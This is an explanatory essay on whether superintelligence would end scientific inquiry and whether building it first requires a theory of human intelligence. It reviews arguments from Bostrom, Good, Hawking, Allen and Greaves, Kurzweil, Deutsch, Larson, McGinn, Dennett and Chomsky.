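# Would superintelligence end scientific inquiry? The arguments, the evidence, and the role of understanding human intelligence

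## What the question means and the argument behind it

The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. For about sixty years, mathematicians, physicists, philosophers and computer scientists have asked what would happen to science if someone built one. It might discover everything there is to discover, leave human scientists with nothing to do, or simply speed up research. They have also asked from the start whether anyone can build such a machine before understanding how humans think. If not, the science of the mind must come first, and the prospects for superintelligence depend heavily on how hard that science is.

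### Superintelligence and scientific inquiry

*How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) described a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", with scientific creativity first in its list of examples. Bostrom left open what such an intellect would consist of (a digital computer, a network of computers, or brain tissue grown in a dish) and whether it would have experiences. He excluded companies and the scientific community because, although they can do things that no individual can, they are not intellects, and nobody can hold a conversation with "the scientific community". This exclusion matters here because the scientific community is what does science at present. A machine could outthink every individual physicist and still achieve less than physicists do together.

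Others define superintelligence differently. Hector Zenil of King's College London, whose team devised a test of superintelligence for today's AI models, told Nautilus' *Looking for Signs of Intelligence in Chatbots* (2026) that he means a system flawless at picking out the key features of data and at predicting whatever is predictable. A machine could surpass every human scientist and still fail that standard. The economics blogger Noah Smith uses a much lower one. In Noahpinion's *Superintelligence is already here, today*, he argues that current systems qualify because they handle most of the kinds of thinking that only people could once do, although he grants that people still do some things better. By Smith's definition, superintelligence has already arrived without ending science, but the question is still open under Bostrom's.

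Intelligence may also not be a single quantity. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* criticises the usual picture of machines progressing from narrow skill through human level to superintelligence, and points out that intelligence can only "grow exponentially" if all intelligences can be ranked in one order from less to more. If they can't, a machine might surpass people at proving theorems but remain worse than them for decades at choosing which experiment to run. Machines could then take over inquiry in some fields but not in others.

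Scientific inquiry here means the search for true and explanatory answers about the world, including mathematics, whoever or whatever carries it out. Some would restrict it to human understanding. The essay *Science with ASI* (artificial superintelligence) holds that an oracle with the answer to every big question would not leave science solved, because science is about our own understanding. It cites Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which left mathematicians with more questions about elliptic curves than they had before. Nautilus' *Science After Super Intelligence* draws a similar line between science as a supply of useful results and science as the pursuit of understanding. If science is defined as human understanding, it ends when people can no longer follow it, even if machines keep making discoveries. Under the broader definition, science could continue after that point.

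### Four outcomes

*Completion* means that inquiry ends because every answer that anyone could find or would want has been found. *Theories of Everything* (2012) discusses a view of this kind, that physics will end after a last burst of intense effort, much as explorers ran out of new places to find on Earth.

*Exclusion* means that inquiry goes on, but people can no longer contribute to it or follow it. In *Catching Crumbs from the Table*, a one-page story in the journal *Nature*, Chiang (2000) imagines human scientists who have published no original research for 25 years and spend their careers deciphering the papers and devices of "metahumans". The metahumans are genetically altered people, but superintelligent machines could leave scientists in the same position. Some physicists now expect something similar. Mario Krenn of the University of Tübingen foresees computer-made solutions in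 physics that physicists cannot understand, and he calls the prospect a dystopia, according to 72news.ru's *Физик описал антиутопию будущего науки из-за ИИ* (2026), a Russian report on a forthcoming book by the science journalist Grace Huckins. He does not think the problem is fatal, because software might break such solutions into manageable pieces.

*Abandonment* means that inquiry stops while questions remain, because no person or machine pursues them. A partial case is what Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* calls "hypernormal science", in which AI keeps improving predictions within existing theories while the capacity to ask new kinds of questions declines. The case is partial because research continues, but without those new kinds of questions.

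*Acceleration* means that inquiry goes faster and people can still take part or understand the results. In *A golden age of science is coming* (Noahpinion), Smith expects this outcome. He argues that the number of trained human brains has always limited research and that data centres full of AI researchers would remove the limit.

Writers who seem to contradict each other often have different outcomes in mind. Smith contrasts his optimism with the view of the science journalist John Horgan, who argued in *The End of Science* (1996) that the greatest discoveries have already been made. But Smith is concerned with a shortage of researchers, while Horgan is concerned with a shortage of things to discover. If Horgan is right, adding machine researchers would bring science to completion sooner, and Smith himself allows that AI may eventually meet diminishing returns. Having more researchers also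 doesn't guarantee that people can keep up. Asimov Press' *The Legibility Problem* warns that AI systems may express their findings in concepts that do not map onto human ones, leaving discoveries buried in output that no human institution can parse. AI could therefore accelerate science in one decade and exclude people from it in the next.

### Hawking's lecture and Good's machine

Stephen Hawking separated completion from exclusion as early as 1980, in *Is the End in Sight for Theoretical Physics?*, his inaugural lecture as Lucasian Professor of Mathematics at Cambridge. The text is in Hawking (1994), *Black Holes and Baby Universes, and Other Essays*. Most of it concerns completion, specifically whether physicists could have a complete theory by 2000. Johnston (2018), in *Hawking on the end of theoretical physics*, gives Hawking's answer as "maybe".

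By his standard, a complete theory had to supply the local laws of physics, explain the initial conditions of the universe, and contain no constants that physicists could set to any value they liked. He thought that either such a theory exists, or there is only an endless chain of better theories, or observations beyond some point follow no theory at all. He favoured the first possibility because gravity ought to set a smallest scale, below which there are no further layers of structure. Yet he did not think a complete theory would finish science. Dirac's equation in principle covers all of chemistry, but physicists had solved it only for the hydrogen atom, and knowing the equations that govern biology had not turned the study of human behaviour into applied mathematics.

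He turned to machines only at the end. Computers still needed human direction, he said, but if their recent progress continued they might take over theoretical physics altogether, so perhaps "the end is in sight for theoretical physicists, if not for theoretical physics". The possibility he described is exclusion, and he offered it as a "slightly alarmist note" supported only by extrapolation. He later gave up on the complete theory. *Godel and the End of Physics* (Hawking, 2002) reopened the question of whether anyone will ever find a complete form of the laws of nature, and *Theory of everything now impossible, says Hawking* (Tes, 2004) reported that he had changed his mind. His remark about physicists doesn't depend on a complete theory, because machines could push people out of physics even if physics never ends.

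The older source is I. J. Good, a statistician at Trinity College, Oxford. His *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) describes a machine that far surpasses any human, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still, and this "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good concluded that the first such machine is "the last invention that man need ever make", provided that it is docile enough to tell us how to control it. Some quotations of the passage, including Gizmodo's, omit this proviso. The philosopher David Chalmers, in *The Singularity*, credits Good with the basic argument for an intelligence explosion.

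Good claimed only that people would no longer "need" to invent anything. He left open whether they would stop inventing and whether anything would remain to discover.

His paper also contains the premise about understanding, in a passage that gets much less attention. He wrote that to design the machine, we must understand more about "the human brain or human thought or both". He offered his own theory, which modified the psychologist Donald Hebb's proposal that groups of neurons work together as "cell assemblies". He expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain vast artificial neural circuitry whose behaviour his theory would only partly explain. Machines would then design all the later machines, on principles he declined to guess at. Good's premise therefore required more understanding, not a finished science of the mind, and only for the first machine. Later versions of the premise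 are much stronger.

### Three meanings of "understanding human intelligence"

Understanding intelligence can mean knowing a procedure that produces it. Engineers produce today's AI systems by gradient descent, which adjusts the numbers inside a neural network a little at a time so that its output improves. *Intelligence Isn't Ineffable*, part of If Anyone Builds It's online supplement to a book on the dangers of superintelligence, describes such systems as "grown". Engineers can grow one without knowing what the finished numbers do.

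Knowing the mechanisms of the brain, by contrast, means knowing what neurons do, how they connect and how those connections change. Bostrom had this kind of knowledge in mind in 1998 when he described building a superintelligence by imitating the brain. The builder would need powerful hardware, the brain's learning rules, a suitable starting architecture and a rich stream of sensory input. He guessed that the brain might use as few as two or three learning rules and thought that neuroscience was close to finding them. The starting architecture worried him more, because nobody knew how much of it the genes specify.

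An explanatory theory of thought would explain how a person gets from a problem to an idea. It would describe thinking at a level above neurons, in terms general enough to apply to other problems too. According to the supplement, scientists can say a lot about single neurons, and anybody can say that Bob went shopping alone because he was angry with Alice, but very little connects those two levels. In this report, a *theory of human intelligence* means an explanatory theory of thought that is good enough to design a system that thinks as well as a person does.

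A person can have one kind of knowledge without the others. The programmers of Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, could explain every part of their program without referring to brain science. The makers of large language models (neural networks trained first to predict text and then to carry out tasks) know how to build them but can't explain most of how they work. Whole brain emulation, running a copy of a particular brain on a computer, would require extensive knowledge of the brain's mechanisms, but the copy might work even if its makers had no theory of thought.

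Explaining consciousness, or why it feels like something to be a thinking creature, is separate from all of this. Bostrom's definition does not require a superintelligence to be conscious. The neuroscientist Christof Koch, in Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?*, likewise calls for a science of intelligence and raises consciousness as a further question. When Horgan, in Scientific American's *Facing the End of Science*, names the mind as the great hole in our knowledge, he means chiefly how matter produces consciousness. That question could remain unanswered forever without preventing anyone from building a machine that thinks, unless human-level thinking requires consciousness.

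### The argument in steps

In its strong form the argument has four steps.

1. A superintelligence would far surpass people at scientific inquiry.
2. Once it existed, inquiry would end by completion or abandonment, or people would lose their place in it by exclusion.
3. People cannot build a superintelligence until they have a theory of human intelligence.
4. People either can reach such a theory or cannot.

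Step 1 is true by definition and step 4 by logic, so the dispute is over steps 2 and 3 and which half of step 4 is true. Step 2 does not follow from step 1, because a machine that does science better than people might accelerate their work. Steps 3 and 4 concern only whether and when the machine arrives, and they allow three answers.

(a) *Superintelligence requires a theory of human intelligence, and people can reach one.* If so, people must largely finish the science of human thinking before the machine exists, and the machine cannot do that work for them. This could take a long time, especially if, as the technologists Paul Allen and Mark Greaves claimed, each advance in understanding a natural system reveals more complexity and slows the next. Koch leans mildly toward this view. In 2015 he wrote that ignorance of what "intelligence" means was hampering the design of general AI, but he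 saw no principle that would prevent a machine from being more intelligent than any person alive.

(b) *Superintelligence requires the theory, and people cannot reach it.* Then superintelligence never arrives, so it cannot end science, though science might still decline for Horgan's reasons or for lack of money. This answer needs two strong claims to both be true, and the supplement disputes the second. Scientists once wrongly thought that chemistry could not explain life. Brains that evolved to make handaxes also designed nuclear reactors, which suggests that one general pattern lies behind many different feats. That is a fair reason to think there is something to understand, but a weaker reason to think that humans can understand it.

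(c) *Superintelligence does not require the theory.* In that case, it may arrive with the human mind still unexplained. If Anyone Builds It's *What makes you think people can build superhuman AI* argues that gradient descent has carried AI a long way without any understanding of intelligence, and that natural selection produced human intelligence without understanding anything. The example of natural selection refutes the claim that intelligence can never arise without a designer who understands it. But gradient descent's record covers only progress so far, and the two sides dispute whether the same method leads all the way to superintelligence. If it does, explaining the human mind would be one more open problem for the machine, and people might or might not be able to follow its solution.

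Much of the appeal of step 3 comes from using "understanding intelligence" in two senses. If the phrase means only having some procedure for building an intelligent system, step 3 is trivially true and gives no reason to expect a delay while neuroscience catches up. The argument has force only if the phrase means having a theory of human intelligence, and the trivial truth of step 3 in the first sense doesn't support it in this one.

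### Which evidence bears on which step

Whether superintelligence requires a theory of human intelligence (step 3) depends partly on how engineers built existing AI systems and how much brain science they used. A machine that was as capable as a person in every area, and was built without such a theory, would almost refute the claim. Less capable machines built without one are weaker evidence against it. Philosophical arguments and mathematical proofs about whether a computer can imitate human thought are also relevant to this step.

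Experiments on brains are relevant to whether people can reach the theory (step 4). They measure how far present methods get, but even repeated failures cannot prove that every future method would fail. Proving that requires an argument about the limits of the human mind, and such arguments come from philosophy.

The closest thing to an observation of what happens to inquiry afterwards (step 2) comes from chess, Go, protein structure prediction and, since 2026, parts of mathematics, where machines have overtaken people or begun to. In those fields anyone can check whether people gave up, fell behind or got better. Proofs that no method can answer certain questions count against completion in its most literal sense, but not against the idea that everything worth knowing might run out. Statistics on the pace of research are relevant to acceleration, but they describe machines well short of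 Bostrom's definition. Economic models cover more capable machines only by assuming how much those machines would add.

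## Philosophical arguments that superintelligence needs a theory of the human mind

In October 2011 Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and his colleague Mark Greaves published *The Singularity Isn't Near* in MIT Technology Review. They were responding to the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expects machines to surpass human intelligence around 2045, an event he calls the singularity. Allen and Greaves did not rule it out, but in the passages that *Existential risk from AI* reproduces, they call it "a very long time coming" because nobody can write the software without a deep scientific understanding of cognition. The physicist David Deutsch reached a similar conclusion a year later from the philosophy of knowledge, as did the computer scientist Erik Larson in 2021 from the theory of inference.

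### Allen and Greaves on where the software would come from

AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* breaks the argument into premises, all of them about whether human-level AI could exist by 2045:

1. Human-level AI needs the right software as well as powerful hardware.
2. The software must come from a detailed scientific understanding of the brain, from duplicating brains, or from building something equivalent to a brain from scratch.
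3. Brain science is unlikely to reach the necessary understanding by 2045.
4. Engineers are unlikely to duplicate a brain by 2045, because even with a good scan they would have to know how the parts behave.
5. AI research is unlikely to build an equivalent from scratch by 2045, because it is far from doing so and is not speeding up exponentially.

Premise 1 answers Kurzweil's main evidence, the long exponential growth in computing power for a given price, because faster hardware only runs the same programs sooner. Allen and Greaves's most important claim here is that the software "requires a prior scientific understanding of the foundations of human cognition", as quoted from their article in *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011). They wrote that Kurzweil's timetable would need a massive acceleration in understanding "every facet of the human brain", which covers the brain's mechanisms as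 well as a theory of thought.

That claim is stronger than the argument around it. If the software can also come from duplicating a brain or building an equivalent from scratch, then understanding cognition is a precondition only if both of those routes require it. Allen and Greaves argue something like this about duplication. A scan shows the parts of a brain and how they connect, but a working model must also capture what the parts do. Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* recounts their comparison to simulating a bird, where a complete diagram of the anatomy would not show how the bird flies. Allen and Greaves have no such argument about building from scratch. They say that AI research is far from success and not accelerating, which is a forecast based on the state of the field in 2011. Their case that a theory must come first therefore depends on an estimate of how fast engineers would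 progress without one.

Allen and Greaves expect slow progress in brain science, brain duplication and AI research because of what they call the complexity brake. As researchers go deeper into a natural system, they need more and more specialised knowledge to describe it, and their theories grow more complicated. This slows brain science directly, slows duplication because it depends on brain science, and slows AI research in the same way. Allen and Greaves add that discoveries about the brain arrive irregularly. Nobody could have scheduled the discovery of long-term potentiation, the lasting strengthening of a connection between neurons after repeated use, or of the columns of cells in the cortex, or of neuroplasticity, the brain's ability to reorganise itself.

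These examples show that progress is uneven, but not that it slows down. AI Impacts objects more generally that qualitative remarks about slow progress and a long way to go do not show whether a field will miss a particular date, and that a proper test would need comparable measures of progress in brain science and in AI. The brake also concerns the full description of a natural system, and an engineer may need much less than a full description. The Wright brothers flew in 1903 using measurements from their own small wind tunnel, long before anyone had a full account of how birds fly.

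### Kurzweil's reply and the size of the genome

Kurzweil replied in the same magazine a week later. In *Kurzweil responds*, he complained that Allen had borrowed the title of his 2005 book, *The Singularity Is Near*, apparently without reading it, and had cited only a 2001 essay (Kurzweil, 2011). The book did anticipate the objections. *Responses to contrarianism in AI (luddites, pessimists, and victims of negativity bias)* lists the book's replies to critics, including one to "the Criticism from Software" and one to "the Criticism from the Complexity of Neural Processing".

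Allen and Greaves objected that Kurzweil's "law of accelerating returns" is not a law of physics. Kurzweil replied by comparing it to thermodynamics. Individual technology projects are unpredictable, he argued, but the price of computing follows a smooth curve, just as a gas behaves predictably even though nobody can predict the path of a single molecule. When one technology reaches its limit, as vacuum tubes did, researchers move to another. This is a reasonable defence of a forecast about hardware, but Allen and Greaves were worried about software. Physicists can derive the behaviour of a gas from the statistics of its molecules, but nobody has derived a rate at which people come to understand the mind. *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen*, which sides with Allen, adds that past success with hard problems does not guarantee that every hard problem will be solved.

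Kurzweil took Allen to be saying that every structure and neural circuit in the brain is unique. He replied that this is impossible, because such a brain would need hundreds of trillions of bytes of design information, and the genome, which the design comes from, contains far less.

The larger figure is easy to reproduce. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, so identifying the neuron at the far end of one connection takes about 36 bits. Doing that for 100 trillion connections takes roughly 450 trillion bytes. According to Skepticblog's *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* (2010), the genome holds about 800 million bytes, which Kurzweil thought would compress to about 50 million. In Edge's *One Half an Argument*, he had put the compressed size at only 23 million bytes, smaller than Microsoft Word. Even using the 50 million estimate, the list of connections would be about nine million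 times the size of the compressed genome.

Kurzweil concluded that the brain must be highly repetitive, with about a billion pattern-recognising units in the cortex and billions of repeated arrangements of neurons in the cerebellum. The genome specifies processes of growth, in which connections begin partly at random and then organise themselves. This part of the argument is sound, because the genome cannot list the brain's connections one by one, so fairly compact rules, together with chance and experience, must produce them. People who want to build an intelligent system therefore don't have to start by describing every circuit in an adult brain.

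But a short set of rules may still be very hard to find or understand. Fermat's Last Theorem takes one line to state, and mathematicians needed more than 350 years to prove it. The rules also don't work alone, because a cell reads its genome with machinery inherited from another cell. Kurzweil accepted that turning a genome into a brain "is not straightforward". Skepticblog notes that he and the biologist PZ Myers, one of his critics, agree that nobody can reverse-engineer the brain from the genome. Researchers have to examine the brain itself. Kurzweil also granted that the estimate leaves out what a person learns after birth, but observed that AI systems can learn too.

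The genome argument shows that a fairly compact procedure for producing intelligence exists, because embryos carry it out. But it doesn't provide that procedure in a usable form, nor does it provide the brain's mechanisms or a theory of thought. Kurzweil still wanted researchers to learn how each type of neuron works and how the brain's modules connect, and then to borrow the brain's methods. He also remarked that much of AI had progressed "without significant insight as to how the brain performs similar functions". That remark answers Allen and Greaves better than the genome argument does, because if it's right, AI doesn't have to wait for brain science.

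### Deutsch on programming creativity

Deutsch, an Oxford physicist and a pioneer of quantum computation, published *Creative Blocks* in the magazine Aeon in 2012. In the abridged version from the Oxford Martin School (2012), he argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a program with every cognitive ability characteristic of people, must be possible. This is because computation is universal, meaning that a general-purpose computer with enough time and memory can emulate anything that physical objects do. Yet he thought the field of AGI had made no progress in sixty years because of bad philosophy.

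Deutsch holds that people's distinctive ability is to create new explanations. Following the philosopher Karl Popper, he says they do this by conjecture and criticism, guessing at an explanation, looking for faults in it and discarding what fails. He argues that programmers cannot specify this ability as they specify others. The full essay gives the example of a program meant to produce a new explanation of dark matter. Programmers cannot define its task by listing the acceptable answers, because if they had the list, the program would not be creating anything new. A LessWrong discussion, *Creative blocks*, quotes Deutsch's claim that this ability is "qualitatively different from all other functionalities" and calls him "pretty clueless" on the point.

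Deutsch concludes that somebody must explain how people create explanations before anybody can program a computer to do it. He says that this problem belongs to philosophy, not to computer science or neurophysiology. On this view, even a complete wiring diagram of the brain would not provide the necessary theory of thought, which a philosopher might develop without studying neurons.

The weak step is inferring that nobody can produce the program because nobody can specify its outputs. Designers who cannot list good explanations may still be able to run a search that rewards something measurable and produces a system that can create them. Deutsch would object that creative work has no fixed measure of success. In Sana's podcast interview *David Deutsch*, he contrasts adding 357 to 753, which has a definite goal, with gardening, where the gardener works out what the garden should be while making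 it. That is a fair description of gardening and of much science, but it covers how a creative mind works once it exists and leaves open what sort of process could produce one.

Deutsch also argues from genetics that, because humans can create explanations and apes cannot, the information for this ability must lie in the few differences between human and chimpanzee DNA. He therefore finds it plausible that a single idea separates researchers from AGI, though it would have to be "one of the best ideas ever". Like the argument from the size of the genome, this argument relies on length as a measure of difficulty. A small change may also depend on what it modifies. A two-line correction to a large program is useless without the program, and the human differences act on an ape brain that already perceives, remembers and learns. If the missing piece is small, a blind search is also more likely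 to find it, which weakens Deutsch's case for doing the philosophy first.

Language models have not changed Deutsch's mind. He told Sana that they let him write perhaps twice as fast and are going in "a great direction", but one that is "almost the opposite" of the direction of AGI. Gustav Söderström, co-president of Spotify, suggested that since engineers had roughly copied the biological neuron and the output looks like people's work, the simplest explanation is that the models do what people do. Deutsch disagreed, pointing out that a lot of what people do only applies or recalls existing knowledge. When the host asked what a sign of AGI would be, Deutsch said it would be a published theory of what general intelligence is and why a program with a certain property would have it, not something in the machine.

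TelecomLive's *'Would that be enough to convince you'* reports that the publisher Mathias Döpfner surprised Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, by bringing David Deutsch in live from Oxford at an event in Berlin on 24 September 2025. Altman asked Deutsch about a future GPT-8 that solved quantum gravity and could explain why it had chosen the problem and how it had found the solution. The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story* reports that Deutsch said this would be convincing evidence of general intelligence, although he maintains that nobody can test for AGI the way they test ordinary software.

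This concession is important because it means Deutsch's claim that the theory must come first could be refuted. If OpenAI produced such a system by training, with no published theory of general intelligence, Deutsch would have convincing evidence of a general intelligence that nobody had known how to explain beforehand.

### Larson on inference to the best explanation

Larson's book *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) starts from the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce's distinction between deduction, induction and abduction. Deduction draws out what the premises already imply. Induction generalises from cases, as when someone who has seen a thousand white swans expects the next to be white. Abduction, or inference to the best explanation, goes from a puzzling fact to a guess that would explain it. Someone who finds the street wet in the morning guesses that it rained, then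 drops the guess on noticing a leaking hydrant.

Early AI programs mostly made deductions from rules that people had written, and machine learning makes inductions from data. Larson argues that common sense and scientific discovery both depend on abduction, that deduction and induction cannot be combined to produce it, and that nobody has a theory of abduction precise enough to program. He objects that people who treat human-level AI as inevitable are ignoring a problem that nobody knows how to solve, though he does not claim that machines will never be capable of abduction.

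Larson's argument requires fewer assumptions than Deutsch's. Deutsch rejects induction as an account of how knowledge grows, while Larson allows that it works within limits, so a reader can accept Larson's argument without accepting Popper. But Larson still infers too much from the training method. Training a network to predict text is a form of induction over a very large sample, but much of that text consists of people explaining things. To predict the next line of a medical diagnosis well, a network may have to learn something that works like guessing at causes. Researchers would have to examine what the trained network does to find out whether it has learned this, because the inductive training method doesn't settle the question. Larson may be right that nobody can write a program for abduction by hand, but this would stop AI only if abduction had to be programmed that way.

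### Evolution as a counterexample

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) and its online supplement, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares use natural selection to argue that engineers can produce a mind without knowing how minds work. In *The Singularity*, Chalmers also cites evolution as a reason to think that human-level AI is achievable.

The example of evolution shows that intelligence can arise without a designer who has a theory of it, but it is much weaker evidence that engineers can succeed without one. Evolution worked on enormous populations of animals for hundreds of millions of years. Its success on Earth also reveals little about how often such a process succeeds, because nobody could ask the question on a planet where evolution had failed to produce intelligence (a selection effect). On the other hand, engineers can choose a goal, move a good component from one design to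 another and start from existing human knowledge, none of which evolution could do. These considerations affect how long an unguided search might take, but they don't show that a theory is strictly necessary.

Deutsch agrees that creativity evolved, but his account of how it evolved weakens his own argument. He told Sana that it evolved for receiving culture. Early humans learning a complicated skill had to work out what another person was trying to do, because apes' way of copying behaviour fails once the purpose becomes complex. For hundreds of thousands of years, people only rarely used the same ability to think of something new, such as a better way to make a campfire. If that's right, a process that favoured learning from others produced the ability to create explanations as a by-product, without a theory of explanation or a list of acceptable outputs. The dark matter example seemed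 to rule that out.

The evolution reply therefore removes knowledge of the brain's mechanisms and an explanatory theory of thought as strict requirements. Engineers still have to find a procedure that works and that they can carry out and pay for, whereas evolution ran without anyone knowing its procedure.

### Training without a theory

Gradient descent is a procedure of this kind, at least up to the level it has reached so far. It builds from scratch, an approach Allen and Greaves ruled out only on the ground that AI research was moving slowly. It has also gone further than some experts expected. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell told Quanta Magazine's *The Joy of Why* in 2026 that she "never would've dreamed" the field could get this far just by training models on huge amounts of human-made language and images.

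People who think the theory must come first can reply that evolution had no examples of human thought to learn from, whereas a language model learns from the writings of people who could already think. Its makers may therefore have copied the products of human intelligence without reproducing the ability behind them. Following Deutsch, the forum post *Why I no longer find rationalist AI safety arguments* argues along these lines that language models remix their training data, that AGI will not emerge from scaling, and that belief in "minds from matrices" resembles the old belief that meat turns into maggots. The comparison is not decisive, since life did once arise from non-living matter without a designer.

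A better test is whether trained systems produce explanations that the human record did not contain. Their solutions to open mathematical problems in 2026 are evidence against describing their output as a "remix". They are weaker evidence against Deutsch's view, because a mathematical problem usually comes with an agreed standard for a solution, and he is interested in cases where the thinker has to choose both the problem and the standard.

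Training has therefore let engineers build present systems without a detailed account of the brain or a theory of thought. But without a theory of what general intelligence is, they can judge a system only by its behaviour, and they may disagree for a long time about whether it is generally intelligent.

### Copying a brain

In *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, Cannon (2011) replied to Allen that scanning technology lets people model and simulate systems they do not understand. Similarly, a photocopier can copy a page in a language its owner cannot read.

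A photocopier only has to reproduce the marks on a page, but a copy of a brain has to reproduce how its cells' activity and connections change. A still image does not show this, as Allen and Greaves's bird example illustrates. Copying a brain therefore requires knowledge of its mechanisms, though not an explanatory theory of thought. Whoever makes the copy would also have to decide which details matter. If chemical processes inside neurons, or the glial cells that surround them, play a part in thinking, a copy that omits them may fail.

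Center on Long-Term Risk's *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* makes fun of this kind of worry by imagining a sceptic about flying machines, who protests that birds flap while the machines use propellers and fixed wings, and that a diagram of bones, muscles and wing surfaces may be too coarse to model how a bird flies. Aeroplanes flew despite these differences. The comparison counts against the view that an artificial mind must resemble a brain in detail, but it doesn't help someone who wants to copy a particular brain, because an aeroplane is not a copy of any bird.

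Even a perfect copy would only think as well as the person it came from. Running it faster would help in some fields and not in others. As Deutsch told Sana, a pure mathematician who can think ten times as fast will think ten times as much, but an astronomer who needs three years of data from a satellite still has to wait three years. To make the copy think better, its makers would have to know what to change, which would again require a theory. Without one, they could try changes more or less at random and keep those that helped, as evolution did, but only if they could tell which changes were improvements.

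## Philosophical arguments that the human mind cannot be fully understood

Allen and Greaves, Deutsch and Larson all think that a theory of the mind is missing, but none of them argues that people could never find one. The philosopher Colin McGinn and the linguist Noam Chomsky come closer to arguing that. They think evolution gave people a mind with particular limits, and that part of the explanation of the mind may lie beyond those limits. Horgan became pessimistic because of the record of brain research instead. How much these views bear on superintelligence depends on whether they are about consciousness or about thinking.

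### McGinn on the link between brain and consciousness

In *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989), McGinn argues that people will never find out how brain activity produces conscious experience, because they are "cognitively closed" to the answer. He defines a type of mind as cognitively closed to a property or theory if it cannot form the concepts needed to grasp it. Monkeys, for example, are closed to electrons because of the limits of their minds, even though electrons exist.

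McGinn thinks a mind can understand a question but be unable to grasp the answer. He imagines a creature whose every idea is a copy of something it has perceived, which is how the philosopher David Hume thought human ideas worked. The creature could notice that a gas in a sealed container presses harder when it gets hotter, and wonder why. But the explanation involves molecules, which the creature cannot perceive and therefore cannot conceive of, so it could never understand it.

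He is nevertheless sure that the link between brain and consciousness is natural. Brain states cause conscious states, so some property of the brain, which he calls P, must account for this. He refuses to treat the link as a brute fact or a miracle, just as biologists do for the origin of life. He thinks the problem defeats us because of its type rather than its complexity, and he even suspects that the explanation is fairly simple, because consciousness appeared early in evolution and many animals have it.

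People might look for P by introspection or by studying the brain. Introspection shows what an experience is like, but not how it depends on the brain. It also shows people only their own kinds of experience. A general theory of how brains produce experience would explain how a bat's brain produces the experience of echolocation, so anyone who understood the theory would have to grasp what that experience is like. McGinn thinks people can't, so he concludes that they can't understand such a theory either.

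McGinn argues that studying the brain cannot reveal what produces consciousness, because the senses present things in space. However closely scientists look, they find smaller parts in various arrangements, and experience doesn't seem to consist of small parts arranged in space. Scientists can also infer things they cannot see, as they did with molecules, partly by imagining much smaller versions of visible objects. But McGinn holds that such inferences introduce only what the data require. Explaining the physical events in a brain, he thinks, requires only more physics and chemistry, never consciousness or whatever produces it.

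This last step is doubtful, because scientists ask people what they see or feel while recording their brain activity, which makes reports of experience part of the data. McGinn could reply that this produces only a list of correlations, but explanations often start from such lists. Mendeleev arranged the chemical elements by their regularities in 1869, decades before physicists could explain the pattern. McGinn expects this case to be different partly because nobody can imagine what the explanation would look like.

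Vlerick and Boudry (2017), in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, object to this appeal to bafflement. They distinguish being unable to state a true theory from being unable to grasp one intuitively. Physicists can calculate the behaviour of a particle that is, in some sense, in two places at once, even if none of them can picture it. Similarly, people might find the true theory of consciousness and still feel that it makes no sense. This is a good answer to McGinn's remarks about mystery, but his claim about what scientists can infer from physical data is a separate argument and needs the reply above.

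### Dennett's reply

The philosopher Daniel Dennett (1991) called the thesis embarrassing in *The Brain and its Boundaries*, his Times Literary Supplement review of McGinn's book *The Problem of Consciousness*. The monkey is a poor example, he wrote, because it does not understand questions about electrons either, so it "isn't baffled, not even a little bit". He challenged McGinn to name a creature that definitely understands a question but could never understand the answer. If understanding a question involves knowing what would count as an answer, no such creature should exist. Dennett added that Chomsky and the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who also believe in limits of this kind, credit people with the ability to understand infinitely many sentences, and he asked why these would not include the sentences that state the solution.

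Young children give McGinn a partial example, since they can wonder about something before they can follow the explanation. They grow out of this, so it isn't permanent closure, but it does show that asking a question and understanding its answer are different abilities. The point about sentences is weaker, since most English speakers can parse "every elliptic curve over the rationals is modular" without any idea what it means. Dennett's challenge rightly puts the burden of proof on McGinn, but it does not refute him, and Dennett accepts that some things might defy human understanding forever.

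Dennett's other objection, a better one, concerns McGinn's claim that a solution would need radically new concepts, at a level between experience and the physical hardware of the brain. Dennett replied that cognitive scientists and AI researchers were already working at such a level, that of software, and that McGinn hadn't looked at their findings. Arias Domínguez (2019) likewise complains in *La clausura cognitiva permanece abierta* that McGinn disregards the disciplines whose limits he claims to draw.

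McGinn would deny that any description of software explains why experience feels like something, and philosophers still disagree about that. The dispute matters much less for intelligence, because a theory of thought would be an account of the brain's software.

### Chomsky's problems and mysteries

Chomsky distinguishes *problems*, which human minds can in principle solve, from *mysteries*, which they cannot. In *Science, Mind, and Limits of Understanding* (2014), he defends this distinction on biological grounds. The genes that enable a human embryo to grow arms and legs also prevent it from growing wings, and he expects that whatever gives the mind its abilities likewise limits them.

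Chomsky's favourite example is a rat in a maze. Rats can learn complicated mazes, but in a prime-number maze the rat has to turn right at the second, third, fifth, seventh and eleventh branches, and so on. He says no amount of training will teach a rat to do this, because it lacks the concept of a prime number. He cites no experiment. A rat might memorise one short maze of this kind, but it would presumably get lost as soon as the maze got longer. He adds that what counts as a mystery depends on the species. People lack the mental abilities that ants and bees use to navigate, although people can sometimes match the results with instruments.

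Human minds almost certainly have some limits, but it is hard to know where they are. Chomsky gives gravity as an example of such a limit. Galileo, Descartes and their contemporaries felt they understood a thing when they could describe it as a machine whose parts push on one another. Newton's gravity acted across empty space, which Newton himself considered absurd. According to Chomsky, scientists then quietly gave up trying to make the world intelligible and settled for intelligible theories about it.

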